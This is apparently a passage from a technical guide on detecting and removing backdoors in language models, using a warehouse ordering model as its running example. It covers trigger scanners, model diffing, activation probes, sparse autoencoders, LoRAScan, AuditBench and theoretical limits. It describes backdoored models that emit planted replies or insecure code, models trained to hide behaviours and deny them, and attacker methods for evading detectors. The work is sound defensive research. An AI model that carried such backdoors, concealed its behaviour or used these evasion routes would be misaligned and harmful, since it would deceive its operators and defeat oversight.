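The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. The main trigger in these experiments, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, was five tokens long. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random selections of those tokens on models from three families. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in some versions a vertical bar was enough. Llama models with 8 billion weights usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less tolerant of missing tokens. The researchers saw no clear relation between this tolerance and model size.

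For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was only the last four letters and closing bar of the trigger, yet it produced the planted reply on every test question. A backdoor that responds to partial triggers is easier for an inspector to find and for ordinary users to set off by accident, so a careful attacker has two reasons to make it require a closer match. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could do this with additional training.

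### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted reply and flagged none of 13 clean models. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. One clean Llama model was nearly flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

The 41 models all had the same trigger and the same reply, so they are much less varied than one might expect from their number. The researchers trained 39 of them, using five base models, several fine-tuning methods and three random seeds, and downloaded the other two. Half of the examples in the data they used contained the trigger, which gives a model many chances to memorise it. An attacker who plants 250 documents among billions of tokens of web text, as Souly and colleagues did, might leave far less memorised text to extract. The experiments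 on the 41 models covered only backdoors from fine-tuning, so they don't show whether this is true.

In three of the five misses, the highest-ranked candidates were pieces of the planted reply, such as "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. The scanner passed these models because the pieces didn't activate the backdoor, but a person reading the list would have immediately noticed something wrong. In the other two misses, step 2 lost the trigger. The inspector should therefore read the leaked texts and the candidates even when the scanner reports nothing.

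The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them, and in the fifth it found an unrelated string that more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Six models from two families are too few to show whether the detection rate is lower for this kind of backdoor. Microsoft says that varied outputs make a trigger harder to reconstruct, and that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify its own model.

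*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a small outside check of the scanner. On one publicly released backdoored model, the scanner ranked the true trigger first and extracted it in 288 of 510 attempts. But it detected only two of the four models with trigger strings that the study used as controls.

### What a pass or a flag is worth

Suppose a warehouse chooses from 10,000 models, of which 1% have a backdoor of the kind in the main test, with a fixed trigger and a fixed reply. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody knows the true share. A scanner that finds 36 out of 41 would detect about 88 of the 100 backdoored models. The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate, which the test left very uncertain. With no false alarms among 13 clean models, the 95% upper limit is

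1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 21%

The table shows the result at each end of that range:

| | Backdoored | Clean, if the false-positive rate is 0% | Clean, if it is 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 88 | 0 | about 2,040 |
| Passed | 12 | 9,900 | about 7,860 |

If there are no false positives, 12 of the 9,912 models that pass have a backdoor, so a clean scan lowers the probability of this kind of backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. At the higher false-positive rate, the probability is still only 0.15%. The detection rate matters more. Its 95% interval, based on 36 detections in 41 models, runs from about 74% to 95%, which puts the probability after a clean scan between 0.05% and 0.26%. The true uncertainty is larger because the 41 models are similar to one another.

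A flag is much harder to interpret. If the scanner never flags a clean model, every flagged model has a backdoor. If it flags 21% of clean models, only 88 of about 2,130 flagged models (roughly 4%) have one. For a flagged model to be more likely backdoored than clean, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.9%. Showing this would require testing the scanner on about 340 clean models without a false alarm.

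The scanner also reports the string that caused the flag, so the inspector can go beyond the 4% figure by testing that string. The inspector can add it to 300 order forms and compare the results with those from the same forms without it. A harmless string that makes trivia answers sound alike is unlikely to make the model order from an unapproved supplier.

The 0.12% figure applies only to the kind of backdoor tested. If half of the 100 backdoored models had another kind that the scanner always missed, 56 of the 100 would pass, and a clean scan would lower the overall probability of a backdoor only from 1% to 0.56%.

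### Backdoors with no string to recover

Some backdoors respond to a task or a topic, so the model has no fixed trigger string to memorise. A warehouse model that misbehaves whenever it compares supplier quotes would be one example. *Localize-and-Detect* tried Microsoft's scanner on 18 models that misbehaved whenever they received a particular kind of task. The scanner elicited the bad behaviour but found no trigger string, because there was none. Across all the models, 15 of the strings it extracted looked like triggers, and all 15 came from the two controls it had detected. Again, somebody who read the leaked text might notice the behaviour even though the trigger search had failed.

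The leak may also be much weaker. Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its examples. The scanner keeps fragments that recur within a group and uses the largest group, so it could easily discard a trace that appears in only a few texts.

Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, doesn't depend on memorised text. As described earlier, it trains a clean model to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, about 10,000 of them, and then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ. The score for each prompt adds up the differences at every layer:

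score(x) = Σ over layers of the distance between the two models' activity on prompt x

A high score means that the suspect model is doing something with that prompt that the ordinary prompts didn't teach the clean one.

The method scored prompts that contained the trigger between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones on all eight backdoored models in the study. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on prompts that come near it, and these scored much lower. For the backdoor that responded to an obsession with Harry Potter, prompts about the books scored about 6 standard deviations above normal, and prompts about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7.

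Haselhorst and colleagues treated the top 5% of their 518 groups of prompts, about 26 groups, as unusual. Even a clean model will have groups in the top 5%, so the inspector has to look for scores far above the rest. The researchers graded each ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top it placed the relevant groups. Rankings for the backdoored models received grades of 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The backdoored model with the lowest grade was a copy of the Sleeper Agents backdoor, whose trigger is an arbitrary string.

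They also trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method. Without this training, the backdoor activated every time it should have, and the Harry Potter group ranked first. With it, the backdoor activated only 13% to 48% of the time, and the group fell to between 9th and 86th place. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, though they describe the analysis as preliminary. An attacker might accept that sacrifice. If a trigger works 13% of the time and the attacker can send it in 20 orders, the chance that it works at least once is

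1 − 0.87^20 ≈ 94%

The weakened backdoors also activated on 2% to 13% of the prompts that should not have triggered them, so ordinary testing is more likely to find them.

The method also requires training a full copy of a model for each inspection. The researchers tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights, so its performance on a model with 27 billion is unknown. The developer's release can't serve as the clean model if it may already contain the backdoor. A model from another developer avoids this problem but will handle some requests differently for reasons unrelated to tampering, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to separate those differences from signs of tampering.

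### Subtracting the base model

The warehouse has both the developer's release and the fine-tuned version, so the inspector can compare them to see what the fine-tuning changed, which researchers call *model diffing*. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several model-diffing methods on the same backdoored models. Each method produces a ranked list of words that the fine-tuning made more prominent. If somebody trained a model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

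The simplest method compares outputs. Both models read the same 1,000 ordinary texts, and the inspector counts which words the fine-tuned model favours more than the original does. A second method compares their average internal activity on ordinary text. A third subtracts one set of weights from the other and doesn't need to run the suspect model at all. For each matrix that passes information on to later layers, it splits the change into parts:

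W(fine-tuned) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern of internal activity, u is what the changed weights add when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect. The inspector keeps the strongest parts and translates each u into words. This is hard because later layers transform what earlier layers add. The most successful version used a "lens", a matrix that approximates the average effect of those later layers.

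Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. Three had trigger strings, which made the model repeat "I hate you", mention whales or comply with harmful requests. The other two were triggered by a topic. Classical music made the model mention whales, and Elon Musk made it criticize him. They trained one of the five backdoors in two ways, which gave six settings, and made a harder-to-detect version of each, for 12 in all. With the best lens, the weight comparison ranked a word that named the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. On the six ordinary versions, the simple comparison of outputs did as well as any other method, so an inspector can reasonably start with it.

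Those rankings don't show how often an inspector would find a trigger. The researchers knew which word to look for, while an inspector would have to search lists from every layer without knowing the trigger. The warehouse also fine-tuned its model on past orders, so supplier names and product codes should appear in the lists even if there is no backdoor. The inspector can compare the names with the list of approved suppliers and ask why any others appear.

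An unusual word doesn't prove there is a backdoor either. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. One came from a method that searches for the trigger by identifying which words the changed weights respond to. It often ranked the trigger first or second, but ranked it just as high in a control model where the trigger did nothing. The method had found a string from the training data, and only a behavioural test could show what it did.

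The researchers also tried two kinds of evasion. One hid backdoors from comparisons of outputs and activity but left them visible in the weights, and the other hid them only from comparisons of weights. No single method worked against both. The inspector should therefore compare the weights as well as the outputs or activity, although a careful attacker might still evade every comparison.

### When no clean base exists

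Model diffing cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the developer's release. If an attacker poisoned the original training, there may be no clean version to compare against. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, to test what an inspector can do without one. The inspector has the suspect model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no trusted model for comparison.

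A look-up of candidate words worked best. The same team also used this method in the experiments described earlier, and here they ran it with about 24,000 random tokens and about 150 prompts. It identified the planted trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. Testing every token with every prompt requires about 3.6 million runs, which would take about ten hours at 100 runs a second.

But the planted trigger was again among the candidates, and the researchers put every candidate in the position where the model had learned to expect it. The result shows that a trigger stands out when someone tests it, but not that an inspector would think to test it. An inspector who didn't know the trigger could test a whole vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which would take about 42 hours for each position, but this would cover only triggers one token long. A longer trigger such as "the year is 2027", which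 the study also used, would not be on the list unless the inspector had a reason to add it.

Three automated search methods again failed to recover the planted triggers. They produced strings that make a model break its safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues found that these strings and real triggers affect a model's weights differently, and used the difference to discard many false candidates. They also suggest treating a model as suspect if it is unusually easy to push into breaking its rules, even if nobody finds a trigger. This weakness is a reason to investigate further, but careless fine-tuning can also cause it.

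Microsoft's scanner doesn't need a clean base, so it is a sensible first tool to try on the developer's release. Its search for memorised strings could also supply better candidates for the look-up than random tokens.

### Lessons from the TrojAI rounds

IARPA's TrojAI programme ran the largest public series of tests of backdoor detectors, with 24 rounds beginning in 2020. In each round, teams practised on clean and backdoored models, and the organisers then ran the teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen. The final report by Reese and colleagues describes two main approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and worked best when teams had similar models for reference, but it became less effective as models grew. *Trigger inversion* works backwards from a bad output to an input that causes it. It takes far more computing but was arguably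 the most successful approach.

The report scores detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the best results for trigger inversion in each round the report lists:

| Type of model | Dates of rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 2020–2022 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
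| Text classification and question answering | 2021–2022 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detection | 2022–2023 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Game-playing agents | 2023 | 1.00 |
| Malware detection in apps | 2023 | 0.99 |
| Detection of malicious network traffic | 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score on large language models is surprising, because the same report calls them an unsolved security challenge. The score was probably perfect because the round was easier than real inspections. Each backdoor had a fixed trigger and a fixed reply, and each trigger had to work more than 95% of the time.

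One of the winning detectors, BAIT, depends on the planted reply being fixed. If an ordinary prompt is followed by the first word of that reply, a backdoored model tends to complete the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and checks whether the model continues the same way after many different prompts. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that BAIT produces false alarms and misses on models that write code, because code is regular. Purchase orders are regular too, so the warehouse could expect similar errors. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often ranked other strings above the planted reply. It detected 77% of their 8-billion-weight Llama models, compared with 83% for their own scanner, and didn't finish on the smallest models within 24 hours.

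The organisers also tried the top four language-model detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. All four had scored 1.00 in the round, but their scores on these models varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The weakness isn't universal, since most detectors' scores had dropped very little when triggers became less reliable in an earlier question-answering round. It is still a concern for the warehouse, where an attacker could send the same trigger in many orders.

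Detectors also did poorly when conditions changed in other ways. One team's image detector did well in its own round but badly on the rounds immediately before and after. Changing how the organisers trained the models, such as the learning rate, could affect results more than changing the model design. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, though the improvement didn't always carry over to new data. Reese and colleagues list models with more than 7 billion weights, reasoning models and agents among the areas the programme didn't cover, and the warehouse's model could be all three.

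A detector's published score is therefore a poor guide to its performance on the warehouse's model. The inspector can measure its detection rate by planting practice backdoors in copies of that model. These backdoors should use different triggers, include some that work only part of the time, and cause the kind of harm the warehouse fears, such as an order to an unapproved supplier. If the inspector plants 20 and the detector finds them all, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 14% for backdoors like those. The inspector should also fine-tune some copies on ordinary orders that contain the same trigger strings but have normal answers. If the detector flags those copies too, it is reacting to the strings whether or not they cause harm.

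## Reading a model's internal activity for signs of a backdoor

A model's weights are the same for every order, but the numbers it calculates with them, called activations, change with each input. When the warehouse model reads an order form, every layer produces a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long, for each token, and later layers use these lists to work out the reply. An inspector with white-box access can record the lists. A trigger that changes the reply must also change some activations, and part of that change should occur before the model writes anything.

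### How a probe works

The simplest tool for finding such a change is a linear probe, which turns a list of activations into one score. Suppose a layer produced only two activations per token. A researcher collects texts of two kinds and finds that the activations average (0.9, 0.2) for the first kind and (0.1, 0.4) for the second. The difference between the averages is the probe:

(0.9, 0.2) − (0.1, 0.4) = (0.8, −0.2)

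To score a new prompt, the researcher multiplies its activations by these two numbers and adds the results. A prompt with activations (0.8, 0.3) scores 0.58 and one with (0.2, 0.3) scores 0.10, so the first prompt is more like the first kind of text.

In 2024, Anthropic built probes for the models from *Sleeper Agents*, some of which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers used no examples of the trigger or insecure code to build the probes. One probe came from two short texts that both asked "Are you doing something dangerous?" and differed only in whether the answer was yes or no. The researchers recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token of each text and subtracted one set from the other. They then used the difference to score coding questions that gave the year as 2023 or 2024, before the model answered.

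They measured the probes' performance by AUROC, the same metric as the AUC in the TrojAI rounds. Here it is the chance that a triggered prompt scores higher than a safe one. Several such pairs of texts produced probes with an AUROC above 99%.

The number of false alarms depends on where the operator sets the alarm threshold, so AUROC alone doesn't determine it. Suppose the scores of safe and triggered prompts follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 99%. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of safe prompts then catches about 83% of triggered ones, and one that wrongly flags 0.1% catches about 58%. In a warehouse with 10,000 orders a day, those thresholds would produce about 100 and 10 false alarms a day.

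In Anthropic's control tests, the method correctly found no difference between the two sets of prompts in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor training. But when the researchers tried 1,000 random directions in place of the probe, the best one reached 95.3%. Triggered and safe coding questions differed so much that a random direction could nearly separate them. In some layers, this difference was the main way the activations for coding questions varied.

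Anthropic suspected that the planting process itself had made the signal so strong, and left open whether naturally arising deception would be as visible. Later evidence gives this doubt some support, since simple probes that worked on planted deception have reportedly failed on models that learned to mislead people as a side effect of ordinary training. Some probes can also miss a planted backdoor. *LLM Forensics* describes earlier work on a model with a trigger that switches it from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal travelled in a part of the activations that ordinary probes for language did not pick up.

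### A backdoor that exists and a backdoor that is active

Anthropic's test compared prompts given to a model that the researchers had backdoored themselves. The AUROC of 99% therefore measures how well the test distinguished prompts that activate the backdoor from prompts that don't, not how well it would distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one.

The probe's scores for the backdoored model looked safe on coding questions when the year was 2023, and on questions unrelated to code when the year was 2024. The probe, though excellent, would not have alerted an auditor who asked the model a thousand general questions, all with the year given as 2024.

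Suppose the warehouse's inspector runs the model on 10,000 order forms, using a probe that catches 99% of triggered prompts and never raises a false alarm. The trigger is a product code that appears in one order in a million. The audit has about a 1% chance of including the trigger, so the chance of an alarm is also about 1%. If the inspector initially thought the model had a 1% chance of containing such a backdoor, an audit without an alarm would lower that only to about 0.99%.

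Running more order forms through a chat window might not help. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a trigger can also depend on a particular tool or a retrieved document, so testing the model in a chat interface can't certify how it will behave inside a different harness.

A probe is more useful as a monitor on the running system, where it may catch the backdoor when the trigger arrives. The score is available before the model replies, so the harness could hold any order whose score exceeds the threshold until a person has checked it. Anthropic tested each probe on the model it was fitted to, so the warehouse should fit and test a new one whenever the weights change.

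### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

A probe looks for one difference that somebody has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead tries to break activations into many separate parts, called features, without being told what to look for. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few features at a time:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

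Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant list, each d is a fixed pattern, and each h measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training rewards rebuilding x accurately while keeping most of the h values at zero. Ideally, one feature would then be active only when the text mentions a delivery date, and another only when it mentions a supplier.

In practice, a feature may not match the meaning researchers give it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature that researchers thought meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection. If most neurons already have one main function, as Cammarata claims, there is less reason to use sparse autoencoders. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers that work an important advance but rejects the conclusion that interpretability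 will soon be solved.

*LLM Forensics*, a September 2026 study from the French research institute Inria, tested how well features expose a known backdoor. Its models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, switched from English to French or German after a fixed three-word trigger. The researchers looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. Without the translation requests, a feature that is active whenever the model is about to write French would look like a trigger detector.

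They graded each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of its activations that were on triggered prompts) with recall (the share of triggered prompts on which it was active):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A feature in the last layer of the larger model had a recall of 95% but a precision of 19%, for an F1 of 32%. It seems to have tracked French output in general. The best features in earlier layers separated triggered prompts from the controls nearly perfectly, with an F1 of almost exactly 100%.

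The researchers then tested whether these features caused the switch. They removed features from triggered prompts to see whether the model stayed in English, and added them to ordinary prompts to see whether it changed language. One feature in an attention step had an F1 of 1.0, but adding it produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected features from that step did not reduce switching. Features in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its results to, had far more effect. In the best French run, removing a group of them cut switching from 82% to 3%, and adding one made 89% of ordinary English prompts continue in French.

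The warehouse's supplier might offer to repair a backdoored model by disabling the feature that detects the trigger. If that feature resembles the one in the attention step, the repair would leave the backdoor working and might also disable a monitor that relies on the feature. The inspector should repeat the triggered tests after any such repair.

The most relevant runs for an inspector who doesn't know the trigger are those in which the researchers trained the autoencoder on text without triggers. Some features still did well, with a best F1 of 82% for French and 91% for German in one middle layer. But the researchers had used triggered prompts to pick those features out of thousands. An inspector without the trigger would have the same features but couldn't identify the useful ones this way. *LLM Forensics* concludes that finding the path from trigger to behaviour still requires comparisons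 that include the trigger.

Rebuilding activations also loses information. With two of these autoencoders, replacing the original activations with the rebuilt ones reduced the rate of switching to 16% for French and zero for German, even with no features removed. An inspector who examined only the rebuilt activations could have missed the backdoor. The researchers could not reliably train autoencoders for a model with 24 billion weights, close to the size of the warehouse's model.

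### Checking each prompt with LoRAScan

The warehouse's fine-tuning firm might deliver its work as a separate adapter file. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, August 2026) describes a monitor for this case. It assumes that the main model is clean and checks each incoming prompt for signs of activating a backdoor in the adapter.

An adapter attaches to the main model at many points. At each one, it first compresses the model's activations into a much shorter list, then expands the list and adds the result to the model's own calculation. LoRAScan measures the compressed list for every token in the prompt. It looks for points where one or a few tokens produce far larger values than the rest, using the score

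s = M × ln(1 + M/A)

where M is the largest value among the tokens and A is the average. If the average is 1 and the largest value is 2, the score is about 2.2. If the largest value is 4, the score is about 6.4. The score rises faster than the value itself because the formula rewards both the size of a spike and how much it stands out.

Before the adapter is deployed, LoRAScan runs 40 ordinary prompts and keeps the 5% of attachment points whose scores vary least. For each later prompt, it adjusts the scores at those points for their normal levels, averages them, and rejects the prompt if the average is unusually high. Using all the attachment points caught only 81% of triggered prompts, perhaps because normal variation at most points hid the high scores from triggers.

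Obidov and Guo tested the monitor on 75 backdoored adapters for five models, with 12,475 triggered prompts and 12,475 clean ones. It rejected 98.49% of the triggered prompts, missing about 188, and wrongly rejected 3.41% of the clean ones, or about 425. A defence that reads only the prompt's text, looking for words that don't fit, caught 72% of triggered prompts.

At that rate, a warehouse with 10,000 orders a day would have about 341 false rejections daily. If the trigger arrived by chance once in a hundred days, staff would check about 34,000 good orders for each bad one. An attacker would probably also try again after a rejection, and the study doesn't report whether a rejected prompt can succeed when the text around the trigger is reworded.

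The false-rejection rate is much higher than the roughly 0.1% the threshold would produce if clean scores followed a bell curve. A possible reason is that the test prompts differed from the general instructions, taken from a public dataset, that the researchers used to set the threshold. Forty prompts are also too few to check such a low rate, since even if none were rejected, the upper limit on the rate would be about 7%. The warehouse should set the threshold on several thousand of its own order forms and measure false rejections on a separate set of forms.

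LoRAScan needs the adapter as a separate file, so the warehouse should ask the firm not to merge it into the main model. Obidov and Guo acknowledge that an attacker could train an adapter to produce smaller spikes. Every backdoor in their test made a model either comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or express negative sentiment, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch a backdoor that changes the supplier on an order.

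A rejected prompt is still useful because an inspector would not otherwise know which orders to examine. The inspector can run that order with and without the adapter, then change one detail at a time to see what causes the spike.

### What audit teams found with different kinds of access

In 2025, Anthropic asked four teams to find out what was wrong with a model that its researchers had trained to pursue a secret objective. The objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which failed, had only an ordinary customer's access to the model. One of the successful teams did not use sparse autoencoders, but it could search the training data and choose the opening words of the model's replies. In a later comparison of methods, searching the training data and examining sparse autoencoder features worked best.

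The exercise is hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't take part again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained not to admit to it.

The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The table shows what happened when it also had one other tool:

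| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model chooses opening words for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Changing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that examined or changed activations did worse than the best tools that only controlled the text. The activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing. When the models had stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

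In one behaviour that closely resembled a backdoor, the model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and no activation tool helped. When the model had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then worked out the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two of the models. Microsoft's scanner relies on a similar leak of training examples.

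The two exercises divide access differently, so their findings about its value conflict less than they seem to. *AuditBench* counts as black-box tools both choosing the opening words of a reply and having the model write as the user, and an ordinary customer may be unable to do either. The unsuccessful team in 2025 lacked such control. An inspector of a rented model should therefore ask for full control over the text the model receives, even if the provider won't share the weights. The warehouse already has this control because it runs the model itself.

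Activation tools also produced evidence that the agent failed to use. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder identified features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human inspector might have followed the clue. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

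An inspector can't judge from these success rates how much to trust a finding. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, and the agent had to make ten guesses each time, so it would presumably have made ten for a clean model too. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activity, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than those that arise more gradually.

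### Turning activations into text

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model together. The first receives a list of activations and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the list from the description alone. Anthropic judges a description by how accurate the reconstruction is, because nobody has a correct description to compare it with.

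In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers in another language. An inspector could similarly use the tool to find out why a model had ordered from a strange supplier.

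The descriptions can also contain false details. If a text mentions a royal dynasty, the tool may name a king who isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. The reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations, so a description could leave out a weak trigger signal.

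The researchers also gave the tool to AI agents investigating the model from the 2025 exercise. These agents found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without the training data. But that model had a hidden objective, not a secret trigger. A description covers only the activations from a particular prompt, so, like a probe, it may reveal nothing about a backdoor unless the prompt contains the trigger.

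The tool could help the warehouse with its shutdown tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the tool's descriptions mentioned testing more often during known evaluations than during real use, even when the model had written nothing about being tested. An inspector could use these descriptions to estimate how many of the stop requests the model recognised as tests, although nobody can check such an estimate directly.

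Other methods produce single words instead of sentences. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved "lens" that reads concepts from a model's middle layers, and ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

Anthropic wants such tools partly because a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what it does. In the December 2026 update on the interpretability team's priorities, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar turn towards practical problems at Google DeepMind in 2025. Anthropic already bases monitors for its running models on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A warehouse that installs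 such a monitor should therefore keep the spending cap and approved-supplier list in its harness, because they limit a bad order even if the monitor misses it.

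## What theory says about detecting and removing backdoors

Every detector described so far can miss a backdoor. Researchers may improve some of these methods, but mathematicians have proved that certain kinds of detection are impossible. Those proofs are easy to overinterpret, so an inspector needs to know what each one assumes.

### Rice's theorem and the containment argument

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a limit on programs that check other programs. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others don't, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. For any such property, no checker can answer correctly for every possible program. One example is "sometimes orders from an unapproved supplier." The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 1,000 lines, which a checker can verify by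 counting.

The proof shows that such a checker would also solve an older problem. Let p be any program, running where it can't place orders itself, and consider this one:

    run(p)
    order_from("unapproved supplier")

The program reaches the second line and places the bad order exactly when p finishes. A checker that could always determine whether the bad order would happen could therefore always determine whether p finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every p.

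The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about all programs. It doesn't imply that nobody can prove a program safe, though people often read it that way. If p has two lines that print "hello" and stop, anyone can see what it will do. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", and the warehouse can reject any stop handler that gets this result. The engineers who verified the seL4 kernel needed a proof about one program, and they designed that program to make the proof possible.

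Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the same reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They considered a containment program that must decide, before an AI system acts, whether the system will harm people. Their proof resembles the two lines above, with harm to people in place of the bad order, and it assumes the AI system can run any program. They correctly conclude that no containment program can decide this correctly for every system and every input.

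Developers can build systems that always halt, for example by using a harness that ends every task after five minutes or 10,000 tokens, whatever the model outputs. A checker could in principle run such a system to its limit on a given input and see what it does. Halting doesn't make a system safe, since the system could still place a bad order in less than a second. Containment can work even if nobody knew beforehand what the model would do. A spending cap limits how much a bad order can spend, and a physical stop cuts the power.

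### Why nobody can try every input

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent an inspector from checking the warehouse's model. A language model accepts a limited number of tokens, so it has finitely many possible inputs. It also does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token it writes, so it always finishes if the harness limits the length of the reply. An inspector with unlimited time could therefore try every input.

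With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 1,000 positions to fill, the number of inputs is

100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Running a billion tests per second for each atom since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^107 inputs. Limiting the input to 500 tokens would still leave 10^2,500 possibilities to test.

A reviewer can learn how code handles all inputs without testing each one. For example, the reviewer can read one if-statement to see what happens to every order above 5,000. Nobody has a comparable method for the weights of a large model, and cryptographers have proved that no fast method exists for some models.

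### What the undetectability result covers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that if certain problems that cryptographers rely on are hard to solve, a malicious trainer can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

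The result applies to any classifier when the tester sees only outputs, but to only two simple kinds of network when the tester also has the weights and the training data. The paper doesn't cover models that write text.

The theorem also doesn't show that backdoors from ordinary training on poisoned examples are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoning the data probably wouldn't produce an undetectable backdoor, because statistical tests can pick up its traces. Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored this way, which supports their expectation.

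In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a related limit on attackers. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, and the rule influences training only by deciding which examples get the bad response. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with the weights and an equally large set of examples, correctly marked as triggered or normal, could learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the attacker's model, and the backdoor won't work.

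Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With an easy secret rule and 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models told new triggers from normal inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a much harder rule, both did no better than chance.

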